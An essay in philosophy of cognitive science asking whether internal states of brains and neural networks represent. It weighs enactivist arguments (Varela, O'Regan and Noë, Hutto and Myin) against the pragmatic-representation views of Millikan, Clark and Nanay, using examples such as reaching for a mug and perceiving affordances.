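# Do internal states have to represent? Enactive, pragmatic and representational accounts of brains and neural networks

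## What it means to say that an internal state represents

In cognitive science, psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists try to explain how people, animals and machines perceive, think and act. Most of their explanations appeal to mental representations. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines these as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things, usually things outside the system. For example, when a person sees a mug and picks it up, the usual account is that something in the person's brain stands for the mug, and that operations on this representation produce the arm movement.

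A minority of researchers reject that account. Enactivism is a family of views on which cognition consists in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts it with the classical picture, in which perception turns sensory input into an inner copy of the world. Radical enactivists, following the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, hold that basic perception and action involve no inner content. Other theorists keep representations but hold that the brain represents what the agent can do.

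The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that "representation" in machine learning usually means any internal encoding of a model's input, output or task. That usage works well for engineering, but it becomes contentious when researchers go on to claim that a network represents reality in the sense that a mind might.

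### States, vehicles and contents

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, use "internal state" for any measured condition of a cognitive system, whether or not it represents anything. Examples include the activity that a brain scanner picks up in a small volume of tissue and the activation of units in a neural network's middle layers. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can therefore be right or wrong about it.

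In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan discusses a model of reaching by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. A person sits at a table, looking straight ahead, and reaches for a mug. Signals from the muscles and joints carry the angles of the shoulder and elbow, θ, from which the brain computes the hand's position in visual coordinates, *h* = *f*(θ). It computes the mug's position, *m*, from the image on the retina and the orientation of the eyes and head. The difference vector, *d* = *m* − *h*, is the displacement that would bring the hand to the mug. If, leaving height aside, the hand is at (10, 20) and the mug at (25, 40), in centimetres, then *d* is (15, 20), a reach of 25 centimetres. A further computation converts *d* into changes of joint angle and muscle force, and the cycle repeats as the arm moves, until *d* is zero.

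The neural activity labeled *m* in the model is the *vehicle*, a physical state with causes and effects. Its *content* is what it supposedly stands for, that the mug is at (25, 40). Only the vehicle affects other neurons. The content gives the state what philosophers call a satisfaction condition, the condition under which it represents accurately. If someone has moved the mug and the activity has not changed, the state misrepresents.

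An adding machine shows how distinct vehicle and content can be. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* describes a machine in which two physical states cause a third. Under a mapping from states to numbers, the first two stand for 2 and 3 and the third stands for 5. An engineer could trace every cause in the machine without the mapping, but would then have no reason to call the process addition. But someone could just as easily map the same states to share prices, so a theory of representation has to explain what makes the activity *m* represent the mug and nothing else.

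### Why correlation is not enough

For the philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Egan quotes, representation requires "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong". Correlation is common and doesn't by itself provide this capacity, so it isn't enough that *m* changes when the mug's position changes. A person's heart rate correlates with excitement or anxiety, and therefore represents them on the most permissive concept of representation that Baker and colleagues describe. But when climbing stairs raises someone's heart rate, the heart hasn't misrepresented the person as afraid. Similarly, after a few severe droughts a stump may have fewer rings than the tree had years, and a forester who counts them will get the age wrong. That error is the forester's, since, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads the rings.

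Correlation alone cannot give a state the power to misrepresent. Martínez shows why with a toy theory, which nobody holds, that a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb cause the same state, so its content is "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", which is true in both cases. Every would-be error becomes another thing the state correctly represents. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made this difficulty famous, called it the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate a second side of the problem with a dog. The dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina all lie on the causal path to the same brain activity, so causation alone does not single out the dog. Both difficulties apply to the mug, since a cardboard cut-out in the right place might produce the activity *m*, and the retinal image probably correlates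 with *m* better than the mug does.

A person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach to the left for an object on the right. Baker and colleagues note that activity in the person's visual system still carries just as much information about the object's position as it would without the glasses. A scientist with recordings from both conditions could recover the true position equally well from either. The error shows only in the arm's movement. They consider two diagnoses. The visual state may be wrong about the position, which is the natural explanation, or the rest of the system may be misusing a state that carries perfectly good information. The choice between them depends on what one takes the state's function to be.

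Representing differs from correlating in other ways too. Correlation is symmetric, but the brain may represent a mug without the mug representing the brain. A person can also hallucinate a mug when there is no mug to correlate with. If someone's hand closes on empty air, we can reasonably guess that some internal state produced a movement suited to a solid object. Most theories of content therefore look beyond correlation to what a state is for or how the rest of the system uses it.

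Some researchers have applied these conditions to artificial networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if it carries information, the network uses it, and it can misrepresent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network whose workings closely but imperfectly match a circuit that judges whether two things are the same. The network mislabels some pairs, and a natural explanation is that part of it misrepresents the two inputs as the same. Correlation alone is an even weaker basis for identifying representations in larger models. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a chosen property grows with the size of the model.

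### Affordances

The discussion so far has covered only the mug's position, but the American psychologist James J. Gibson argued that people chiefly perceive affordances. He coined the noun "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. His chapter *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) uses grasping as one example. To be graspable, an object must have opposite surfaces separated by less than the span of the hand. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a large object needs a handle. An adult can therefore close a hand around a wide mug that a small child can lift only by its handle.

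This makes an affordance an odd sort of property. It has to be measured relative to the animal's body, so physical measurements of the object alone don't capture it, but it isn't a matter of opinion or mood either. Gibson wrote that it "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". It also doesn't depend on the observer's needs, so a mug is just as graspable for someone who doesn't want coffee. Gibson also held that people perceive affordances directly. In his view, the light reaching the eye contains enough information to specify what is graspable, and the perceiver picks up that information without inferring anything.

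Gibson accepted that perception can be mistaken. People walk into closed glass doors. Infants placed beside a sheet of strong glass over a drop will often pat the glass and still refuse to crawl onto it. Gibson traced both mistakes to the light, which specified air where there was glass. A defender of representations would trace them to an inner state with a false content, such as "open doorway", and the two sides still disagree about which explanation is right.

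Gibson's followers disagree about what kind of thing an affordance is, partly because he described affordances inconsistently. In 1981 Michael Turvey and colleagues proposed that they are dispositions of objects. A disposition is a property that shows itself only under the right conditions, as the fragility of glass does when something strikes it. A mug's graspability likewise shows itself when a hand with the matching ability meets it under the right conditions. According to the entry on affordances in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this has been the standard view since then and underlies most of the experiments. In 2003 Thomas Stoffregen and Anthony Chemero each argued instead that affordances belong to the animal and its surroundings together, and Chemero described them as relations between the two.

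On the dispositional view, a mug in a locked cupboard is graspable, just as unbroken glass is fragile. The relational view fits Gibson's claim that an affordance points both ways, to the environment and to the observer, but it has more trouble explaining how the mug can be graspable while no one can reach it. Chemero answers that an affordance requires only the existence of some animal that could perceive it. Critics reply that this "could" reintroduces dispositions. They add that a relation that does not yet hold cannot reflect light, so it is unclear how anyone could see it.

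Both camps place affordances in the world rather than in the head, so their disagreement does not settle whether brains represent anything. On either view, an internal state could represent an object as graspable. Other writers place affordances in the head, so the word alone does not show whether a writer thinks brains represent. The designer Donald Norman, whose 1988 book popularized the word in design, treated affordances as a kind of mental representation, and *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) treats them as elements of a predictive model of possible actions.

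### Describing and directing

Content can be *descriptive*, concerning how things are, or *directive*, concerning what to do. Martínez calls these indicative and imperative. The state *m* is descriptive, since it is accurate or inaccurate about where the mug is. A signal to close the fingers is directive. It cannot be false, but it can be a bad instruction, for example if the mug is scalding hot, even when the brain has the mug's position exactly right.

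A single state can have both descriptive and imperative content. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called such states pushmi-pullyu representations. The difference vector is a fair candidate because it gives the gap between hand and mug and also serves as the plan of movement. *Action Representations in Robotics* (2018) reports that Pete Mandik calls a representation action-oriented if its content is at least partly imperative. By contrast, "This mug is graspable" is a description about action, which a person can understand without picking up the mug.

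### Four descriptions of one reach

With these distinctions in hand, one can describe the same movement in four incompatible ways.

On the most traditional description, an internal state maps the mug's width, curve and distance, and which side its handle is on. The state is a structural representation if its parts are related to one another as the parts of the scene are, as on a street map. Its content does not include the hand. Other processes compare the mapped width with the size of the hand and set the grip.

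On a rival description, the state represents the mug as graspable, or as having the size and position that the agent must get right to grasp it. Bence Nanay's account of action is of this type. Suppose an adult and a child look at the same wide mug from the same spot. If both have accurate maps, the maps agree about the mug's width, but accurate states about what each can grasp with one hand differ because their hands differ in size.

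On the enactive or Gibsonian description, eye, hand and mug are coupled, and nothing in that coupling has content. Heras-Escribano, Travieso and Lobo (2024), in *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts*, treat the organism and its environment together as the unit to explain. As the person moves, the light at the eye changes in lawful ways, and those changes guide the next movement. Past dealings with mugs have also given the person practical know-how about what usually follows. Neurons fire throughout, but on this description no state has an accuracy condition, so when the hand misses, the reach has failed but nothing inside was false. Heras-Escribano and colleagues speak of "do not need" arguments against representations. If such an argument succeeds, it removes a reason for believing in representations of the mug, but it does not show that the brain has none.

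Egan offers a fourth description, in which the vehicles are real and the mechanism subtracts vectors. A mariner who knows the way from port to ship and from port to a buried treasure could use the same subtraction to set a course. "The position of the mug" is a gloss that scientists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they wanted to explain. The states must actually track whatever the gloss names, but that leaves several options open. A theorist interested in how a frog survives may read a state in its brain as "fly", while one interested in how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that the same kind of state might have had different content, or none. Martínez raises the usual objection that if scientists determine the content, the theory explains what the activity represents for scientists,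 whereas many people wanted to know what it represents for the brain that contains it.

### What "pragmatic" can mean

Writers on all sides call their views pragmatic but mean different things by it. Some claim that a state's *content* is about action, as with graspability or Mandik's imperatives. Others claim that a state's *function* is to guide action, whatever its content. Seuchter (2020), in *Action-Related Representations*, reports that most theories of grounded cognition, which trace content back to perception and movement, take guiding interaction with the environment to be the main function of cognition. Still others, such as Egan, claim that *ascribing* content depends on its usefulness to the person explaining.

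These claims are independent. A plain map of the mug's position guides the arm without being about action. Egan's view applies as readily to thoughts about Napoleon as to reaching, and someone who believes that brains represent graspability may think this content is as real as the neurons. Neuroscientists use "pragmatic" more loosely still. *Representation biases* (2025) uses the word for the perspective that treats activity as a representation whenever researchers can reliably decode something from it and it has causal effects. The phrase "pragmatic representation" is best kept for a state whose content is what the agent can do, or the properties the agent must get right to do it. Egan's position is called the deflationary view.

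All four descriptions of the reach are compatible with the same firing neurons and the same path of the arm, so no single kind of evidence will decide among them. Philosophical argument bears on what would give a state content. Theorems can show whether success at some class of tasks requires an inner model, and simulations can show whether a particular design can succeed without one. Experiments reveal what information people respond to, and recordings reveal what information brains carry. Intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing the effect on behaviour, is the most direct test of whether the system uses that information.

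## Arguments that perception and action need no inner content

Enactivists disagree about how much to deny. Steiner (2014), in *Enacting anti-representationalism*, separates several claims that are often called anti-representationalism. A mild one is that minds do not work by building detailed inner pictures, detached from action. Most enactivists accept this, but so do many researchers who still posit sketchier, more practical representations. A much stronger claim is that nothing inside an organism ever has content. Few enactivists hold this without restriction, and an argument that establishes the mild claim does not necessarily support it.

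Part of the case for enactivism comes from engineering. Enactivists often cite Rodney Brooks's robots and the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, as machines that work without an inner model. Each example shows only that one particular task can be done without such a model, but enactivists also have more general arguments.

### Organisms and their worlds

Enactivism takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They opposed the idea that the mind's function is to represent a world that exists independently of it.

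Varela and colleagues begin their argument with metabolism. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it falls apart if it stops. Some conditions are therefore good for the cell and others bad, without anyone outside it deciding which. What counts as its environment also depends on the organism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* gives the example of sucrose, which has the same chemical properties whether or not anything eats it, but is food only because some organisms can use it. Similarly, gravity shapes the life of every middle-sized plant and animal, while the random jostling of molecules matters far more to a bacterium. So an organism's environment, meaning the things it has to find, avoid or cope with, does not exist ready-made before the organism. Varela and colleagues say that the organism "brings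 forth" this environment through its own activity. On the classical picture, representing something means recovering features of a world that was already there, so they conclude that cognition is not representation.

The biological premises are easy to accept, but the last step of the argument is harder to accept. Being food for a bacterium is a relation between the substance and the bacterium, and that relation can fail to hold. Suppose a chemist adds a useless substance that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors, and the bacterium swims towards it. The substance is not food, because that depends on the bacterium's metabolism, as Varela and colleagues insist. But nothing in their account rules out that an internal state has wrongly represented the substance as food.

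Much depends on how literally one takes "brings forth". On a modest reading, organisms determine which parts of the physical world matter to them and also change those parts, as plant roots do when they release acids into the soil. This leaves plenty for an organism to represent. If organisms literally created the worlds they perceive, there might be nothing for them to get wrong, but Varela and colleagues did not want to go that far. They offered their view as a middle way between realism and idealism, with colour as the main example.

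The original text leaves some room for representation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Varela and colleagues explained the directedness of action by what a system takes its possibilities for action to be, and by how later situations fulfil or fail to fulfil them. This is close to a satisfaction condition, and a defender of pragmatic representations could accept it almost unchanged. Thompson's later position is also mixed. In 2007 he wrote that autonomous systems "do not operate on the basis of internal representations", but Steiner notes that in 2011 he expressed sympathy for the representations in one theory of mental imagery.

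Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) argue in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* that an organism needs no programmed goals or representations because it has purposes of its own, which arise from the struggle to stay alive. A thermostat, by contrast, has a goal only because someone gave it one. But an organism with its own goals may still need representations to reach them. A squirrel's hunger isn't programmed, for example, but the squirrel may still need some inner record of where it buried its nuts.

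### Seeing as a skill

The sensorimotor contingency theory comes from the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they accept that the brain contains maps of the visual field and that these maps carry information, but they question why activity in a map should produce the experience of seeing. Some scientists point to a special feature of the activity, such as rhythmic firing at 40 to 70 cycles a second, but it is just as unclear why the rhythm should produce an experience.

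O'Regan and Noë's next premise is that nerve signals from the eye are not, in themselves, any more visual than signals from the ear. They compare the brain to a team of engineers operating a remote-controlled submarine after a sea monster has scrambled the cables. At first, the lights on the control panel mean nothing to the engineers. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, they can work out which lights belong to the sensors on the hull and which to those on the robot arms. Seeing likewise has its own laws. The retinal image shifts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. They call these lawful relations between movement and sensory input sensorimotor contingencies. They also appeal to sensory substitution, in which a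 device delivers the information of one sense through another.

Objects have contingencies of their own. A round dinner plate seen face-on projects roughly a circle onto the retina. Tilted 60 degrees away from the viewer, it projects an ellipse half as tall as it is wide, because the height of the image shrinks with the cosine of the tilt. An oval dish half as tall as it is wide, seen face-on, projects the same ellipse, so the viewer cannot tell from the outline alone which object is there. If the viewer moves up to look at each from 30 degrees higher, the height of the plate's image grows to 0.87 of its width, while the height of the dish's image shrinks to 0.43 of its width. O'Regan and Noë propose that an object's visual shape is the whole set of such potential distortions, or the laws that govern them. Most people know these laws so well that they never notice them. One patient who gained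 sight after being blind from birth was astonished by how much a round coin changed shape when it turned.

O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain could detect that a line is straight without ever straightening its image. When the eye moves off the line, the pattern of activity in the visual cortex changes from a fat packet to a thin, banana-shaped one. On the classical view, the brain has to correct this distortion and project the corrected picture somewhere else. But when the eye moves *along* an infinitely long line, the pattern does not change at all, and this would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled. Sensitivity to that invariance would be enough to detect straightness. They conclude that seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on mastery of such laws, and that the world itself can serve as the picture.

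If the argument works, an inner picture is not enough for seeing, and a corrected one is not necessary. Seeing could still involve inner states with content, and O'Regan and Noë did not deny this. As Steiner points out, they accepted that the visual system stores information, and held that seeing lies in "the making use of the representation, not in the having ...".

The more serious worry is that mastery may itself involve representation. One way to master the law of the plate is to store it. A person would then have an internal state to the effect that the ellipse will get rounder as the head rises. If the object is the oval dish, that state is wrong. It therefore has an accuracy condition, which makes it a representation, though one about the results of movement. O'Regan and Noë invite this reading when they write that the brain can abstract a set of laws that "codes shape".

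Alternatively, an agent could have the skill without storing a law. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes a simple mathematical version of the theory in which the agent's sensory state is a list of numbers (a vector *s*) and each action is a matrix *A* that turns the present sensory state into the next one, *s*′ = *As*. The contingency is the way *A* transforms *s*, which is a fact about bodies, optics and surroundings. The agent only has to choose a suitable action for each sensory state, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent to contain a copy of *A*. For example, a fielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball appears to rise at a constant speed and grow at a constant rate. The fielder will end up in the right place without working out where that is. Pak puts "knows" in quotation marks when saying that the fielder's body knows which way to run.

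This version is harder to extend from catching to seeing. Someone who sits still and sees a tilted plate as round seems to have some expectation of how it would look from above, and expectations can be wrong. Noë accepts this consequence. He holds that perceptual experience presents the world as being a certain way, and he objects to detached inner pictures rather than to content itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2021 he described the real task as rethinking what representation and content could be.

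### The hard problem of content

Hutto began radical enactivism in 2005 as a correction to O'Regan and Noë, whose talk of knowledge he thought conceded too much. He and Myin followed in 2013 with an argument they call the "hard problem of content". As Gonçalves (2025) reconstructs it in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, the argument starts from a premise their opponents share, that an explanation of content can use only what natural science recognises. The usual candidate is information, meaning lawful or reliable covariation, such as that between a tree's rings and its age. But covariation alone has no satisfaction condition, so it does not constitute content.

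Theorists must therefore choose between covariation, which is scientifically respectable but supplies no content, and a richer kind of information that already has truth conditions, which assumes what they set out to explain. Hutto and Myin examined the existing theories, judged that none avoids this problem, and concluded that "basic minds" have no content. The term covers most perception and action, such as catching a swirling leaf, finding one's way through unfamiliar terrain or following another person's gaze.

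Most of Hutto and Myin's opponents already agree that covariation is not enough for content, for reasons like Fodor's disjunction problem. To reach their conclusion, Hutto and Myin also need to show that nothing else in nature could supply what is missing, and that if content has not been explained, it does not exist. The second step is weak without further support, because biologists had excellent evidence of heredity long before they could explain it. So the argument challenges anyone who believes in content, but it is only as strong as the case that perception and action can be explained without it.

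Teleological theories try to make up the difference with biological function. Suppose natural selection preserved a state in the frog's brain because it led ancestral frogs to snap at flies. If a pellet now triggers that state, the state has failed to do what it was selected for, and a teleological theorist counts the failure as a misrepresentation. Hutto and Myin agree that selection helps to fix what an organism's responses are directed at, and they call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". But they deny that missing a target is the same as being false. A heart that stops pumping has also failed to do what it was selected for, but nobody would call it mistaken. Teleological theorists therefore have to explain what separates misrepresentation from every other biological failure. They can reply that the frog's state is useful only when there is a fly outside for it to match, whereas a heartbeat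 does not have to match anything.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Marcin Miłkowski, whose 2015 critique Gonçalves discusses, argued that if covariation cannot give content to a frog, it cannot give content to a person who talks. He concluded that Hutto and Myin should accept "semantic nihilism", the view that nothing is ever true or false, including their own claims. They reply that they never meant the argument to cover all minds, and that some thinking, probably the kind that depends on language, "surely involves content". On their account, content arose when people developed shared practices with public symbols and standards for using them correctly. Gonçalves sees at least an explanatory gap here, because radical enactivists have not yet satisfactorily explained how this happened. Other critics object that if Hutto and Myin may set the hard problem aside for language,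 their rivals may do the same for perception.

I don't think the restriction is contradictory, because a community that corrects how its members use a word adds something tree rings lack.

But Hutto and Myin allow that social practices can make content out of contentless materials, so they cannot object in principle to the view that natural selection or individual learning can do it too. The dispute is then about what must be added to covariation for the result to be enough for content, and the fact that covariation alone is not enough does not settle that.

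Gonçalves proposes to dissolve the problem by adopting Egan's deflationary view, on which nobody has to explain how a brain state came to have content of its own. Gonçalves treats the reality of people's beliefs as a separate question, so adopting this view need not lead to semantic nihilism. Gonçalves also argues that both the original and the sensorimotor varieties of enactivism can accept it. However, accepting it largely means accepting Hutto and Myin's position, because they also deny that states of basic minds have content of their own. The remaining dispute is whether scientists should keep using the word "representation".

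### Rotten logs and mailboxes

Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, argue that perceiving affordances already involves content. A log may look fit to sit on but be rotten, and a baseball may look throwable but be glued to the table. Perceptions that can mislead in this way seem to have accuracy conditions, which are enough for content by Hutto and Myin's own definition.

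A radical enactivist can reply, as with the missed mug, that only the action fails. This works well enough if a person sits on the log and falls through it, but less well if a person who isn't tired sees the log and walks past. No action has failed, yet the log looked as though it would bear the walker's weight, and it would not have. The enactivist could say that the walker's readiness to act was unsuitable, but would then have to explain why without bringing back an accuracy condition.

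Another difficulty is that seeing some affordances requires recognising the object. Schlicht and Starzak observe that in many countries a mailbox and a litter bin have much the same physical form, but only the mailbox can be used to mail a letter. To see that possibility, a person has to recognise the mailbox, which takes some knowledge of the postal system. The fit between hand, envelope and slot may be the same for both boxes, so it cannot explain why the person posts the letter in one and not the other. Schlicht and Starzak do allow, following the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, that people may see some simple affordances, those that depend on an object's shape or surface, without first categorising the object. For example, a mug could look graspable to someone who did not know what mugs were for.

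An enactivist can answer that years of posting letters have tuned the person to respond to the markings on the box. Schlicht and Starzak think such answers give too little detail. The brain processes colour, shape and movement separately, as we know from patients who lose the ability to perceive only one of them, and it has to combine them before anything looks like a mailbox. Hutto and Myin's description of organisms as "set up to be set off" by what the world offers doesn't explain how this happens. That complaint is fair, but an enactivist can accept that the brain does this processing without accepting that the processing has content.

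The mailbox example may also support a stronger objection to Hutto and Myin, who allow content wherever the right social practices have shaped a person's thinking. Steiner points out that if people acquire and exercise their basic skills within such practices, there is good reason, by Hutto and Myin's own standard, to think that those skills have content too. The contentless part of an adult human mind might then be very small.

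### Things that are absent or abstract

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described a class of "representation-hungry" problems. Some involve absent things, such as a past event, a possible holiday or a unicorn. Others involve abstract things, such as the category of all objects that belong to the Pope, an example Kiverstein and Rietveld repeat. An absent thing cannot act on the senses, and the Pope's belongings have too little visibly in common for a shared feature to produce the same response to them all. It seems, then, that something inside the thinker must stand in for them.

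Hutto and Myin can attribute many of these problems to language, but that does not help with animals. Schlicht and Starzak mention desert ants, which wander in search of food and then return to the nest in a straight line, and scrub jays, which store food for later. An ant that cannot see its nest must have some internal state that preserves an effect of the outward journey, and that state at least looks like a stand-in for the nest's location.

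Kiverstein and Rietveld take on the challenge without dividing basic minds from higher ones. They deny that our ancestors ever needed to build and store internal representations, which is one of the most sweeping positions in the debate. Their example of planning is a person who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. The train is across town and will not leave for hours, but the person deals with it through things that are present, by checking a watch, leaving the office at a certain time, locking the door and taking the usual route. Each activity constrains the smaller ones within it, and at every stage the person is responding to affordances.

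This describes well how people carry out a routine plan, but it is less clear that it explains why they stick to it. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin, who are sympathetic to the approach, point out this gap in *Distal Engagement*. Someone who has decided to save for a house may turn down an invitation to a new restaurant, although the restaurant and the person's skills are the same as before the decision. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin therefore add long-term intentions to the account. They treat an intention as part of a practice of deliberating and committing oneself, learned through language, rather than as an inner object with content. That may explain the saver's choice, but it doesn't help explain the scrub jay's behavior, because scrub jays have no language.

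Memory and imagination are even harder to explain without content. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro describes imagining the New Jersey house where he grew up, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that he is re-enacting the activity of perceiving the house. He puts himself into the states of readiness for action that he would have there, and pretends to explore the room without making the movements. They argue that if perceiving the poster involved no content, re-enacting that perception involves none either. One objection is that Shapiro must be consulting an inner model of the house. They reply that the relevant correspondence is between his patterns of readiness and the affordances, so he needs no separate model in his head.

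But Kiverstein and Rietveld define a representation as a state that stands in for something in its absence and that can be inaccurate, as when someone remembers green walls as blue. On their own account, Shapiro's readiness occurs when the house is absent, gets its pattern from his past dealings with the house, and may not resemble what he experienced there. A critic can fairly say that this readiness meets the definition. They argue that re-enacting a contentless perception cannot create content, but this defence succeeds only if they have already shown that perception is contentless.

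## Arguments for states that represent what can be done

Enactivist arguments against detailed inner pictures do not rule out more practical representations. In *Between Perception and Action*, Nanay (2013) agrees with enactivists that most movements do not begin with sentence-like beliefs, but thinks giving up representation altogether was a mistake.

Ruth Millikan, Andy Clark and Bence Nanay have each developed a version of this middle position. They differ mainly over whether the states that guide action describe the world, direct the agent, or do both.

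### Describing and directing at once

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a grocery list doesn't match what is in the bag, a shopper should change what is in the bag, but someone taking an inventory should change the list. Millikan proposes that some representations are at once directive, like the shopping list, and descriptive, like the inventory. She named them after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

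One example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. Its function is to bring the chicks to her, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". Coming benefits the chicks only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here". A chick goes to the hen when she calls, without needing to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do.

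Like other teleological theorists, Millikan derives content from function. The call's "proper function" is roughly the effect of earlier calls that explains why hens still make them. A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. The blink reflex, for example, may only rarely keep something out of the eye, but that is still its function. Similarly, a hen that calls where there is no food has misinformed her chicks, however often hens make that mistake.

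Purely descriptive states and goals are useful to an animal only when it combines them, which takes inference. Millikan therefore expects that pushmi-pullyu representations evolved before beliefs and desires. Some pushmi-pullyu representations may be more complex than the hen's call. Honeybees dance to show other bees where there is nectar, but a bee will ignore a dance that points to a place it knows to be a large body of water, so it must check the dance against something before it flies. Millikan suggests that the dance leads the bee to mark a place on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation.

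Millikan also applies the idea to Gibson's affordances. When someone sees a room, the same perceptual state represents how things are arranged and which ways of moving are possible. Millikan counts the possibilities as directive content because, she argues, there is no point in representing a possible action unless the agent sometimes performs it.

This is the least convincing part of the proposal. A person can grasp a mug, throw it or turn it upside down, and it is odd to think that seeing the mug directs them to do all three. Millikan can reply that desires are directive even though people never satisfy many of them. But representing a possibility can be useful for reasons other than directing action. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, points out that people may have good reason to imagine an action that they should not and will not perform. For example, seeing that one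 could knock the mug over is useful mainly for avoiding doing so.

Clark's action-oriented representations also have both kinds of content, but Clark puts more emphasis on their specialisation. Clark wrote in *Being There* (1997) that intelligence rests on "the tuning of basic responses to a real world", a line Hooker quotes in a review of the same name. Gallagher describes action-oriented representations as temporary, agent-centred motor maps whose content depends entirely on the action in progress. An action-oriented representation of a mug would last about as long as reaching for it and be of little use for anything else, whereas a street map serves a tourist and a postal worker equally well and still exists when neither is using it.

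Clark's successors disagree about whether these maps need to describe anything. According to Gallagher, the philosopher Michael Wheeler gives them only directive content, so they contain knowledge of how to negotiate the surroundings rather than of what is there. Nanay finds Wheeler's text ambiguous on this point. The states Nanay himself proposes have only descriptive content.

### Nanay's pragmatic representations

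To pick up a cup, a person has to reach in the right direction, open the hand to the right width and lift with the right force. Nanay argues that the person must therefore represent the cup's location, size and weight. He calls these action-properties, meaning properties that the agent has to represent to perform the action. A pragmatic representation is a perceptual state, usually unconscious, that attributes such properties to an object. How well it guides the movement depends on whether it is correct.

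A pragmatic representation alone does not produce an action, since someone might represent all three properties correctly and still leave the cup on the table. Nanay therefore follows the philosophers Kent Bach and Myles Brand in dividing what immediately precedes an action into two components, one that represents the world and a "conative" one that moves the agent to act. The first component then doesn't have to prescribe anything, which avoids Millikan's problem of instructions that nobody follows. But Nanay says little about the conative component, and Orlandi, in a review of the book *Between Perception and Action*, remarks that it is hard to tell how it differs from a desire.

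Besides accepting inner representations, Nanay disagrees with Gibson about what people perceive. Gibson thought that people perceive affordances and do not attribute properties to objects. Nanay thinks they perceive objects as having many properties, only some of which are action-properties. Someone admiring a landscape from a bench may not be perceiving any action-properties. The difference in perceptual content may be smaller than this suggests, though. Orlandi notes that action-properties, such as an object's size relative to the agent's grip, are relational, and asks how representing a cup's weight for lifting differs from representing the cup as liftable.

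Nanay argues that these states are perceptual by describing a science museum demonstration. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and throw a basketball at a basket. They miss to the left at first but improve with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay observes that during this relearning, the basket always looks to be in the same place and the visitors' beliefs about where it is don't change, but whatever guides their throws does. If it were a non-perceptual state based on their conscious perceptions and beliefs, it should have stayed the same when those did. Nanay concludes that the visitors have another, unconscious perceptual state, which at first represents the basket as being in the wrong place.

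Practice may instead change how the motor system converts a location into a throw, without changing any perceptual state, as in one of the two diagnoses that Baker and colleagues considered for prism glasses. Nanay also appeals to visual illusions that seem to affect how large a disc looks more than how wide people open their fingers to grasp it, but he acknowledges that other researchers have criticised the best-known experiments on these illusions.

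Orlandi has a more general worry about how much pragmatic representations explain. Representing the shape and position of shoelaces may explain how someone ties them, but not why a person who has walked around all day with untied shoes ties them at the door of a smart restaurant. Explaining that takes a belief about what is appropriate in restaurants. Nanay can accept this, because he says that some actions also need beliefs and desires, and that even these actions need a pragmatic representation to guide the hands. His proposal is then more modest than replacing beliefs and desires as the basic units of the mind, but it still conflicts with enactivism.

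Nanay softens even that conflict by allowing that an anti-representationalist could restate most of the book's claims in terms of the properties that perception "tracks". The argument for saying that perception represents these properties is that this gives a simple account of illusions and other errors. For this account to work, Nanay must explain when a pragmatic representation is wrong and what it is wrong about.

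### How success could determine content

Theories of success semantics hold that the content of a mental state depends on the conditions under which the actions it guides succeed. *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations* (Foxall and Pinheiro, 2022) traces the idea to a 1927 paper by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If someone wants to stay dry, opening an umbrella is useful when it is raining, so the belief that leads them to open it is the belief that it is raining. J. T. Whyte proposed in 1990 that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it helps to cause will satisfy the person's desires.

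The word "guarantees" is too strong. The truth of one belief cannot guarantee that the person stays dry, because that also depends on the person being right about what umbrellas do. Even if all the person's beliefs are true, a gust of wind may turn the umbrella inside out.

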